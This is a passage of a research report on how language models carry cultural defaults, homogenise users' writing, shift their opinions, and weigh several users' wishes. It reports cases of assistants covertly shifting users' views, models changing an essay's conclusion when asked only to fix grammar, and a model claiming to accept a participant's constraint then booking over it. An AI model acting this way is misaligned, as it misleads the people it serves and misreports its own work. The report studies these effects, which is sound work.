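| Arabic | 69% | 5% | 4% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% |

A model has no single cultural default that applies to every user, because the language of the prompt changes which culture it assumes. The default also has at least two parts, which are where the model's examples come from and whose values its advice resembles. These can differ, since a model could use examples from Kyoto and still recommend what a typical Finn would do. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured only where the examples come from.

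The amount of text in each language partly explains how wide a range of countries the models named. Across the 24 languages, the range was wider in languages with more pages in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). A wider range isn't necessarily better, since someone who asks about weddings in Amharic may well want an answer about Ethiopia. But models also failed more often in some languages with little text, and 31% of the answers to Hausa prompts named no identifiable place.

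A language's share of the text cannot explain how often the models mention Japan. Russian and German each have more pages than Japanese, yet in other languages the models mentioned Japan about six times as often as Germany and 17 times as often as Russia. Perhaps writers in English treat Japanese culture as something to explain to outsiders, while they rarely label American habits as culture. If so, the many mentions of Japan would not mean that models serve Japanese users well.

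To find out when the concentration begins, the researchers put the English questions to eight pretrained models and their tuned versions. Each figure is an average number of answers out of 1,320.

| | Pretrained | Tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 |
| No usable answer | 243 | 13 |

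The tuned models named more countries in total, but in seven of the eight pairs they spread their mentions less evenly. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning increases the concentration on Japan and the United States. The evidence is stronger for Japan. Pretrained models often gave no usable answer, and if we exclude those cases, Japan's share rises with tuning from 14% to 26%, while the United States' share falls from 28% to 26%.

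The increase in mentions of China comes entirely from the three Qwen models, which are Chinese. The smallest mentioned China 32 times before tuning and 310 times after, while mentions of China fell in all five non-Qwen models. Tuning can therefore shift a model toward its developer's country while also making models from different countries more alike.

For four versions of OLMo, a model family whose developer publishes the intermediate training stages, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 in one version, and mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 in another. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that example conversations do more than raters to set a model's positions. The comparison covers only English, and the pretrained models needed a different prompt with worked examples. When the researchers gave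 that prompt to three tuned OLMo models, Japan and the United States still stood out.

English prompts matter most for a culturally mixed group, because its members often have no other language in common. A Kenyan who writes to a model in Swahili will usually get an answer about East Africa. If she writes in English, the language no longer indicates her country. In their answers to English prompts, the models mention Japan more often than the United States, India or Britain, and those three account for nearly all the references to places where English is an official language.

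## What happens to users whose culture the model does not share

Suppose an Indian employee writes to her manager in English to request leave, using an autocomplete tool whose suggestions suit an American office. She might get worse service, because she has to correct more suggestions than an American colleague would. Her email might become more like everyone else's, which is called homogenisation. Or she might stop believing that such a request needs an apology.

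Worse service, homogenised writing and changed views can occur separately. A writing tool could save a user as much time as it saves her colleague and still remove the courtesies she would normally include. She could also send an email in someone else's style without changing any of her views. Worse service is plainly a loss, but homogenisation is harder to judge because some people use these tools to sound like their colleagues.

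### An experiment with Indian and American writers

The best-known experiment on this question is by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online who had always lived in their own country. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest to write without help.

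Every participant wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words each. Three were short essays about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave, which the researchers included because it might reveal cultural values without asking about them directly.

When a participant in the AI group paused, the tool showed up to ten words in grey, which the participant could accept by pressing Tab. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In a preliminary check, the model adapted its suggestions once the text gave some Indian context.

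| | Indians | Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted in a task | 25% | 19% |
| Time per task without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per task with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Tasks with at least one altered suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI benefited the Americans more, based on productivity per suggestion, which is a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. The Indians scored lower on this measure, even when the researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions. The time savings do not support the conclusion, since the Indians saved at least as much time as the Americans and the difference was not statistically significant.

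This measure divides writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. It does not isolate the benefit of the AI, because it includes the speed a person would have reached alone. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, even if the tool saved them the same amount of time. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions, so they would probably have scored lower even if the AI had saved them as much time.

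The evidence that Indians had to alter suggestions more often is also weak. The researchers drew 100 random samples of the tasks, calculated the two percentages in each, and ran a significance test as if each sample were a new observation. Drawing enough samples this way makes almost any difference significant. The spread of the samples implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the difference, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. People who accept more suggestions also have more opportunities to alter one.

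The celebrity task gives better evidence that the tool served Indian participants poorly. The first celebrity it suggested to an Indian participant never matched the one in the finished essay, and all but one of these first suggestions were Western. But the tool may rarely have guessed an American's favourite either, because there are so many celebrities, and the researchers do not report how often it did.

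### How similar the texts became

The results on homogenisation are stronger. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of texts on the same topic. Cosine similarity is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions, and its maximum is 1.

The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 when neither used AI and 0.54 when both did, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more similar within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

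The p-values for these results are too small because the test treated all pairs of texts as independent. The comparison without AI used 2,784 pairs, but only 53 people wrote the texts, and each text appeared in 24 or 29 pairs. The results are therefore less certain than they look, but this error does not bias the averages.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) used millions of online comments to show that text length can also distort cosine similarity. This is probably not a serious problem here, because the texts in all four groups were similar in length. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and found the risk mainly in those that follow texts over time or use older kinds of embedding.

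Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American writers' texts when only one group had AI, to find out which group was moving toward the other. Indians with AI wrote more like unaided Americans than unaided Indians did, by 0.22 standard deviations. Americans with AI also wrote more like unaided Indians, but only by 0.12. The researchers take the larger shift among Indians as a sign that AI pushes them toward American styles.

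A model that only made people write like Americans should not bring Americans closer to Indians. The results fit better with both groups moving toward the same stock phrases, perhaps with some extra pull toward American writing. The researchers did not test whether 0.22 and 0.12 differed significantly. Since more of the Indians' text came from the model, even a culturally neutral tool might have changed their writing more than the Americans'.

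Agarwal and colleagues anticipate this last objection and reply that greater trust in AI is itself a cultural difference, and that removing it from the analysis could hide the harm it causes. This is a good reason to include it when studying what happens when Indians use such a tool, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the model's Western lean and how much from heavier use.

Another result supports the view that AI moved the Indians' writing toward the Americans'. Without AI, the Indians used a smaller variety of words than the Americans. With AI, their variety rose to the American level, while the Americans' stayed about the same.

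The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, close to the 55% that always guessing "Indian" would have scored on the AI-assisted emails. The email task did not ask about food, celebrities or festivals, so a loss of Indian references is unlikely to explain the whole fall. However, there were only 118 emails, and both groups may have adopted phrases typical of neither.

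The tool probably did more than correct the Indians' grammar. Agarwal and colleagues checked for errors with a program that applies more than 6,000 grammar rules. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only for Americans. However, the program would not detect phrasing that is correct but unusual in American English.

### Diwali and biryani

Agarwal and colleagues also read the Indian participants' essays to see what the AI had changed. A participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. An essay written with AI mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the goddess. Much of the rest could describe a holiday almost anywhere, with new clothes, gifts and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

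The essays on biryani differed in a similar way. One writer working without AI cooked it in the Malabar style with nutmeg, served it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, and mentioned its supposed Mughal origins. Another who used AI praised its "rich flavors and spices" and "aromatic basmati rice". The researchers consider such phrases exoticising because they describe the dish as an outsider would.

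These pairs illustrate well what homogenisation can remove, but different people wrote the essays in each pair, and the researchers chose which pairs to present. The writer who used AI might have left out Lakshmi even without it. Asking the same people to write both with and without AI would have made the comparison more convincing.

There is little evidence that the AI tool changed what Indians chose to write about. Sushi was the favourite food in three essays with AI and none without. Christmas was the favourite festival of 5 out of 36 participants with AI and 3 out of 24 without, nearly the same share. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of essays with AI and 54% without. Agarwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for firm conclusions about these choices.

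### A second test in India and the United States

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 73 Indians and 76 Americans, again using GPT-4o. Among participants who were told nothing about the AI's values, the model wrote 51% of the Indians' text and 22% of the Americans'. This gap in reliance was larger than in the original experiment. But Indians and Americans altered a similar share of the suggestions, which is another reason to doubt that Indians had to do more correcting.

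Gao and colleagues also tested whether people would rely less on the AI if they knew its values. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. In the most successful version, the AI's share of the text fell from 36% to 24%, and the essays became less alike. In two other versions, where participants first answered the questions themselves, the fall in reliance was not significant and the essays were no less alike than without the chart.

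Participants whose own values differed more from those in the chart relied less on the suggestions. Yet Indians used the tool more than Americans did. If Indians' values were further from the model's, something besides values, such as trust in AI or the effort of writing in English, must also affect reliance.

### Japanese and American emails

The most useful recent experiment used newer models and let people write in their own language. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three emails to a boss: one asking for a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they could edit a complete AI draft. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic.

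The researchers measured style by counting apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails had significantly more of them. The table shows how the counts changed when participants used a draft.

| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. This is partly because, in every condition, at least 85% of the words in the final email came from the draft on average, so the emails ended up close to the draft's style whoever sent them. If a Japanese employee already writes indirectly, a direct draft will therefore change the style of their emails much more than an indirect one.

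More importantly, people accepted drafts that did not suit them. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one (87% versus 90% of the final text), while Americans kept about 94% of both. A non-Western model can also have this effect, since the indirect draft changed the Americans' emails more than the direct draft changed the Japanese participants' emails.

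The experiment does not show in which direction ordinary products influence people, because Sakai and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write many drafts and then selected the most contrasting ones. Drafts from Japanese prompts contained more signs of indirectness than drafts from English prompts (10.5 versus 7.8 per 100 words), so a Japanese employee who writes prompts in Japanese would probably get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment.

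The results also apply only to people who wanted a draft. The analysis left out participants who did not ask for one in both tasks, which was 36% of the Americans but 3% of the Japanese. Nobody sent the emails, so participants had less reason to worry about offending a boss.

People who write in their own variety of English may face a similar problem. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet and Chandra (2026) had five models rewrite 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed 71.5% of politeness markers, such as "Respected Sir", 1.9 times the rate at which they removed distinctive vocabulary. No human writers took part, so the study does not show how many of these changes people would have accepted.

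### What readers think of the writer

Homogenisation can also help a writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers edited only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

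More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. When writers used AI, the odds that readers took them for native English speakers were 4.1 times as high, and they also seemed richer and better educated. In a later experiment with real money, readers trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs more. These impressions could help someone who writes in a second language, particularly when applying for a job.

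Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures and made their political opinions seem more extreme. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI misrepresenting their opinions or background, but warnings about such effects did not reliably make them edit more or choose their own version more often. The study did not compare cultures, so it can't show whether immigrants or members of minorities gain or lose more than others.

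*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that classifiers were worse at inferring writers' personal traits after language models rewrote the text, but still did far better than chance. The classifiers' guesses also shifted toward certain kinds of people, so rewriting can give a false impression of a writer as well as a vaguer one.

### Homogenisation outside experiments

If AI makes writing more alike in experiments, published writing might show the same change, but the evidence so far is mixed. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested how well a classifier could identify the native language of people who wrote academic abstracts in English. The classifier's accuracy fell over time, but the larger decline came before modern language models arrived. When the researchers had recent models rewrite abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had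 between any two periods, so heavier use of AI could still speed up the trend.

Other studies have found little or no homogenisation of ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code that people submitted to Kaggle data-science contests between 2019 and 2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but there was no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did.

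Liu and Shu found no sign of homogenisation on two technical question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT appeared, once they corrected for the length of the answers. Before the correction, similarity appeared to rise, but it rose just as much when they replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length. The answers had become longer, which raised their measured similarity under one kind of embedding.

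Neither of these null results contradicts the experiments with Indian and Japanese writers. People rarely have reason to mention a goddess or apologise to a boss in code or technical answers, and the studies did not compare users from different cultures. The null results do show that a large effect among people who accept half their text from a model may not appear in public writing as a whole.

### Changed opinions

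People can use someone else's words and keep their own beliefs, so evidence of homogenisation is not evidence of changed opinions. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their writing, as judged by independent raters, and in a survey afterwards.

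*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports two more experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the opinions of those who wrote alone.

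A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this shifted their opinions less than the autocomplete tool did, so reading the arguments doesn't fully explain the tool's effect. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations.

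The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Opinions again moved toward the AI's side, but not in the control group. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

Being free to ignore a model's suggestions may not protect users from their influence. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", so most saw no reason to resist them.

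*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes one way suggestions might influence people without their noticing. Writers with an opinionated assistant shifted from searching their own memory for ideas to judging and expanding the ones on the screen. The same process could affect writing about culture. Someone deciding whether "lights and sweets" is a fair description of Diwali may not remember the worship.

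An assistant can also change a text's conclusion without being told to take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Essays by people who used it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to remain neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have let it write more.

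Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem by asking models to edit 86 essays that students had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently. An author who does not reread closely would be presenting a different argument as their own.

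None of these experiments measured whether co-writing changes cultural values. The autocomplete studies used assistants designed to promote one side of a policy question, whereas a tool that suggests Christmas to someone writing about Diwali is not designed to persuade. The half-point shift is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary suggestions would change a person's beliefs about family or religion. The researchers also measured only short-term effects. Daily use over several years might have a larger effect, or none if people learn to recognise the suggestions that do not suit them.

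## How one assistant weighs several users

Each participant in the writing experiments used their own assistant. A shared assistant often has to give one answer to several people, such as a restaurant for the whole group, even when they want different things. Whose wishes prevail depends partly on the rule the assistant follows when people disagree, and partly on what it assumes about anyone who has not said what they want. Those assumptions can reflect a cultural default without anyone noticing.

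### Built for a single user

Chat models receive text in labelled parts, such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that this format normally has only one "user" role, however many people are typing. In the interfaces they tested, everyone's messages had to share that role, with the sender's name written into the text, so the model has to work out from the text who wants what.

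Training relies on the same assumption, because each example conversation has one good answer and each answer gets a single score for all users. That score cannot record that an answer suits Tom but not Amina. As the earlier calculation showed, tuning on such scores can nearly erase a view held by 30% of raters.

A shared assistant has several principals, meaning people whose goals and instructions it is supposed to serve. Yang and colleagues describe its task as choosing the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

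w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

U₁(a) is how well action a serves the first person, and w₁ is how much that person counts. Some actions are off limits however high their total. The assistant must not follow a junior person's request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it must not reveal information to people who have no right to it.

This formula can treat people unequally even when their weights are equal. The assistant usually has to estimate how well an action would serve each person, and its estimates may be worse for people whose values the model represents poorly.

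### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three kinds of office scenario, which together make up a benchmark called Muses-Bench:

- Several people give instructions, some of which conflict. The model has to choose which to accept, with higher authority taking priority, and then carry out the accepted ones.
- The model guards restricted information, such as a salary database. It has a list of people who may see it, while others try to talk their way in.
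- The model schedules a meeting. In half of the 216 cases, participants keep some of their constraints to themselves until it asks.

The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models. The score for choosing instructions falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
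| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had the best average of the 26 models but failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases. Most models were worse at carrying out instructions when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for instance, fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones.

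Some of the difficulty comes from having several people in the conversation. Yang and colleagues reran the scheduling task on four models with the same constraints but a single organiser who answered from everyone's calendars, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. In the task with restricted information, GPT-5.2 gave authorised users what they asked for 99.5% of the time when they were alone with it, but only 60.3% when others were present.

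When an assistant schedules a meeting for several people, a participant can lose both voice and influence. In one case, a participant called Rupert told Llama 3 70B that he could not attend at 10:30 on Wednesday because of system maintenance. The model replied that it understood his constraints, announced a consensus, and booked the meeting for that time. Llama 3 70B is an old model, and newer ones schedule much better, but success also fell as groups grew from 2 to 20 people.

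Muses-Bench tests whether models obey stated rules, not whether they are fair to people with different values. A model could get full marks even if it planned every team dinner around one culture's tastes. The simulated users had ages, genders, job titles and temperaments, but no nationality or religion. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work.

One extra test does suggest that an unstated social assumption can interfere with a stated rule. The researchers gave the most authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly assumed senior people should prevail. The drop was only just statistically significant, and the other three models tested were unaffected. Still, the test would be worth running on more models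 because cultures differ in how far they defer to seniority.

### Four ways to choose between two plans

An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one choice. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the rule can matter.

Five colleagues ask an assistant to choose between a wine bar and a restaurant for an evening out. On a scale from 0 (worthless to that person) to 1 (ideal), four of them would score the wine bar 0.6, but the fifth avoids alcohol for religious reasons and would score it 0. All five would score the restaurant 0.45, which they would all enjoy without loving it.

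Four common rules work as follows:

- The sum rule picks the plan with the highest total score.
- The majority rule picks the plan that more people prefer.
- Max-min picks the plan whose least satisfied member is best off. Research on group recommendations, including *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), calls this rule "least misery".
- The Nash product multiplies everyone's scores and picks the plan with the highest result, so a very low score for one person weighs heavily.

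Now suppose the fifth colleague says nothing, and the assistant assumes they would enjoy the wine bar as much as the others would. The last column of the table shows plan A's result under that assumption.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan A with the wrong guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | **2.40** | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Majority | **4 votes** | 1 vote | 5 votes |
| Max-min | 0 | **0.45** | 0.60 |
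| Nash product | 0 | **0.018** | 0.078 |

With accurate scores, the sum and the majority choose the wine bar, while max-min and the Nash product choose the restaurant. With the wrong guess, all four rules choose the wine bar. Max-min protects whoever has the lowest estimated score, and the wrong guess leaves no one with a low one.

A smaller error would also lead the assistant to choose the wine bar. If its guess for plan B stays at 0.45, the assistant switches to the wine bar under max-min once its guess of how much the fifth colleague would enjoy it exceeds 0.45. Under the Nash product, it switches at about 0.14, so it would choose the wine bar even if it correctly suspected that this person would hardly enjoy it.

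The exact formula also matters. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025), which deals with choosing committees, uses a version of the Nash product that in effect adds 1 to each score before multiplying, so a single 0 doesn't cancel everyone else's scores. In the example, this version gives 6.55 for plan A and 6.41 for plan B, so the wine bar wins even when the assistant takes the fifth colleague into account.

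Now suppose the assistant makes the opposite mistake: it infers from a name that the fifth colleague is Muslim and assumes a score of 0 for the wine bar, which this person would love. Max-min would then send everyone to their second choice because of a stereotype. Asking the fifth colleague would avoid both mistakes, although some people might not want to explain their religion in front of their colleagues.

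### The rules that models follow by default

Users rarely tell an assistant which aggregation rule to use. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what models do without that instruction. Each of three models saw two people's numerical ratings of five options and had to recommend one option. In 600 sets of invented ratings and 600 sets of real film ratings, the sum rule and max-min gave different answers.

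In one case, the first person rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. Option C has the higher total (10 against 8), but it leaves the first person with almost nothing. When told to choose a reasonable method themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

The table shows how often each model's recommendation matched the sum rule. Nearly all the others matched max-min.

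| Model | Invented ratings, no instructions | Film ratings, no instructions | Invented ratings, told to choose a method | Film ratings, told to choose a method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

The same two people could therefore get different recommendations depending on which company's assistant they use. None of the models seems to follow a fixed rule either. When Du repeated the same prompt, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

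All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use, so inability does not explain these differences. Without instructions, they made a recommendation at least 93% of the time instead of first asking how to balance the two people's wishes. When the prompt left that decision to the users, the models almost always laid out the options and asked. A group that knows about the problem can therefore get a say in the rule by adding one sentence to the prompt.

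Du's test had no cultural content, and with only two people it could not include a majority and a minority. It also supplied everyone's ratings, so the models did not have to infer them.

### Guesses about people who have not spoken

The five-person example matters in practice only if models make biased guesses about what people have not said. Several studies suggest they do, although none tested a group sharing an assistant.

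The most direct evidence is in *LUCid* (2026), which examined questions whose answers depend on where the user lives. When models had no information about the user, most answers assumed the United States or another Western setting. The models usually didn't ask where the user was or mention that the answer might vary by location. The frequent mentions of Japan described earlier don't contradict this, since a model can choose a Japanese example and still assume that the user lives in the United States.

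*Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) gives weaker support. It compared models' default metaphors, written when the prompt named no culture, with those they wrote for particular countries. For time, death and freedom, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of some other countries, but they did not consistently favour one culture across all the concepts tested. Metaphors are also weak evidence of what someone would enjoy on an evening out.

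Age can be a problem too, for example when a family shares a voice assistant. Most of the speech models tested in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) gave replies better suited to adults than to children when nobody specified a style. The models did not reliably adapt their replies to the speaker's voice.

Models can also infer a user's demographic traits from indirect clues. *DAIQ* (2025) found that they did so from a question alone. It warns that systems may store such guesses in profiles that users cannot inspect or correct. In a group, a wrong profile of one member could affect a decision for everyone.

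Asking a model about a user's demographics may not reveal its assumptions about them. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users did not state their demographics, but some conversations contained content stereotypically linked to a group. That content significantly changed the models' internal representations of the user. Yet when the researchers asked directly about the user's demographics, the models gave the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers.

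A model's stated reasons may not help much either. Rahman and Salam found that every model they tested favoured the Nordic answer to cultural dilemmas. The models mostly cited long-term planning, collective responsibility and achievement, whichever region's answer they had picked, so a user reading such an explanation would have little reason to suspect a regional preference.

The size of these effects is uncertain. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels as signs of who the user is. The conclusions depended on which sign the researchers used, so a test based on names alone could be misleading.

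*AI Tour Meeting* (2026), which uses AI agents to simulate group travel planning, suggests that such agents could one day contribute ideas on behalf of members who cannot take part. This might be better than ignoring those members, but an agent that knows little about them may stereotype them, as simulated users often do.

### Uneven results in group travel planning

In real conversations, an assistant has to find out what people want before it can apply any rule. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this with 650 simulated trips for groups of two to six, such as couples, roommates and families with grandparents. Another model played the travellers. Each traveller began by mentioning one to three preferences, then mostly stayed silent unless the assistant addressed them or a plan violated one of their strong preferences.

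The researchers measured how many of the travellers' preferences the assistant recorded correctly. They also scored how well the final plan served each traveller and calculated fairness as:

fairness = 100 × (lowest traveller's score / highest traveller's score)

In the example of the five colleagues, plan A would score 0 for fairness and plan B would score 100. The formula uses the travellers' own preferences, so an assistant cannot raise its score by guessing that everyone is happy.

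| Model | Preferences recorded | Fairness | Feasible plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 54.2 | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 52.1 | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 48.1 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 44.9 | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 48.6 | 1% |

Eight of the nine models correctly recorded at most 31% of the travellers' preferences, although the prompt told them to ask every traveller for missing details. No model scored 55 or higher for fairness. The low share of feasible plans is less relevant here, because a plan counted as infeasible if it failed any of nine checks, and most errors were missing journeys within a city.

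The fairness results partly reflect the instructions. Cheng and colleagues told the models to maximise the total score across travellers (the sum rule), then graded them on how evenly they spread the benefits. Telling them to maximise the lowest individual score instead (max-min) might have produced fairer plans. The formula also makes some inequality hard to avoid, because a traveller with few strong wishes has fewer points to gain.

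In another respect, the fairness score may be too generous, because the researchers removed any preference a traveller had agreed to give up before they scored the plan. Someone who gave way twice could then appear as satisfied as someone who never gave way. The benchmark limits each traveller to two concessions, but a real group has no such limit, and a member who thinks it rude to refuse might make most of the concessions.

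The way the assistant judges the strength of a preference could cause a similar problem. The prompt told models to give two points to "absolutely not", as a firm refusal, and one point to "try to avoid", as a mild dislike. This works in the benchmark because the simulated travellers follow the same code, but real people do not. Someone from a culture where direct refusal is impolite might say "perhaps we could try to avoid pork" and mean that their religion forbids it. If a blunter colleague who merely dislikes hotpot said "absolutely not", the assistant would give that dislike twice the weight of the religious rule. The Japanese and American emails described earlier make this plausible, but nobody has tested it in a culturally mixed group.

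GroupTravelBench shows that assistants can serve some members of a group much better than others, but not whether cultural minorities are served worse. All its trips were within China, and the travellers' profiles provided no comparison between cultures.

### What researchers have studied so far

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what goes wrong when assistants designed for one person involve other people. It covers 58 studies published between 2023 and September 2026, 38 of them from 2026, and identifies 118 "risk instances", separate cases in which involving another person led to an identifiable problem.

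| Type of problem | Instances |
| --- | --- |
| Private information reaches the wrong person | 52 |
| The assistant obeys the wrong person or misuses someone's resources | 21 |
| The assistant confuses speakers or speaks at the wrong time | 20 |
| The assistant coordinates a group task badly | 17 |
| The assistant disrupts relationships or the surrounding situation | 8 |

Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 problems. For another 70 they had only proposed one, and for 16 the review recorded no response. The counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so privacy failures are not necessarily three times as common as failures of coordination.

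None of the five categories concerns cultural values, and Chen and colleagues describe no case in which an assistant favoured one member's culture over another's. The closest cases involve demographic characteristics in a speaker's voice and group itineraries that left out individual members' preferences. The voice characteristics raised fairness concerns, but no response was recorded. In some other cases, assistants merged several speakers' beliefs and vocabulary, which could erase a minority's way of expressing things.

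This absence doesn't show that the problem is rare. The review searched for situations, such as "multi-user" and "group decision", rather than kinds of harm, so a study of culturally mixed groups could have qualified, but probably few researchers have done one.

The review also found no tested solution for cases where different members mean different things by the same words, as with the polite request about pork, and no method that reliably turns several people's preferences into a workable and fair plan. GroupTravelBench is its main example of the planning gap. Both GroupTravelBench and Muses-Bench are among the 58 studies reviewed, so the review does not independently confirm either.

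## Minority views in AI-led discussions and summaries

A member of a group can have voice without influence. For example, an assistant's notes might include her request that a staff dinner during Ramadan start later, but her colleagues never reconsider the time. Researchers have measured voice, influence, or both in groups that used AI, and more voice often did not bring more influence.

In most of these experiments, the minorities were participants who held an unusual opinion, had information nobody else had, or ranked below the others, rather than members of a cultural minority. Applying the results to culturally mixed groups therefore requires extra assumptions.

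### Summaries of public opinion

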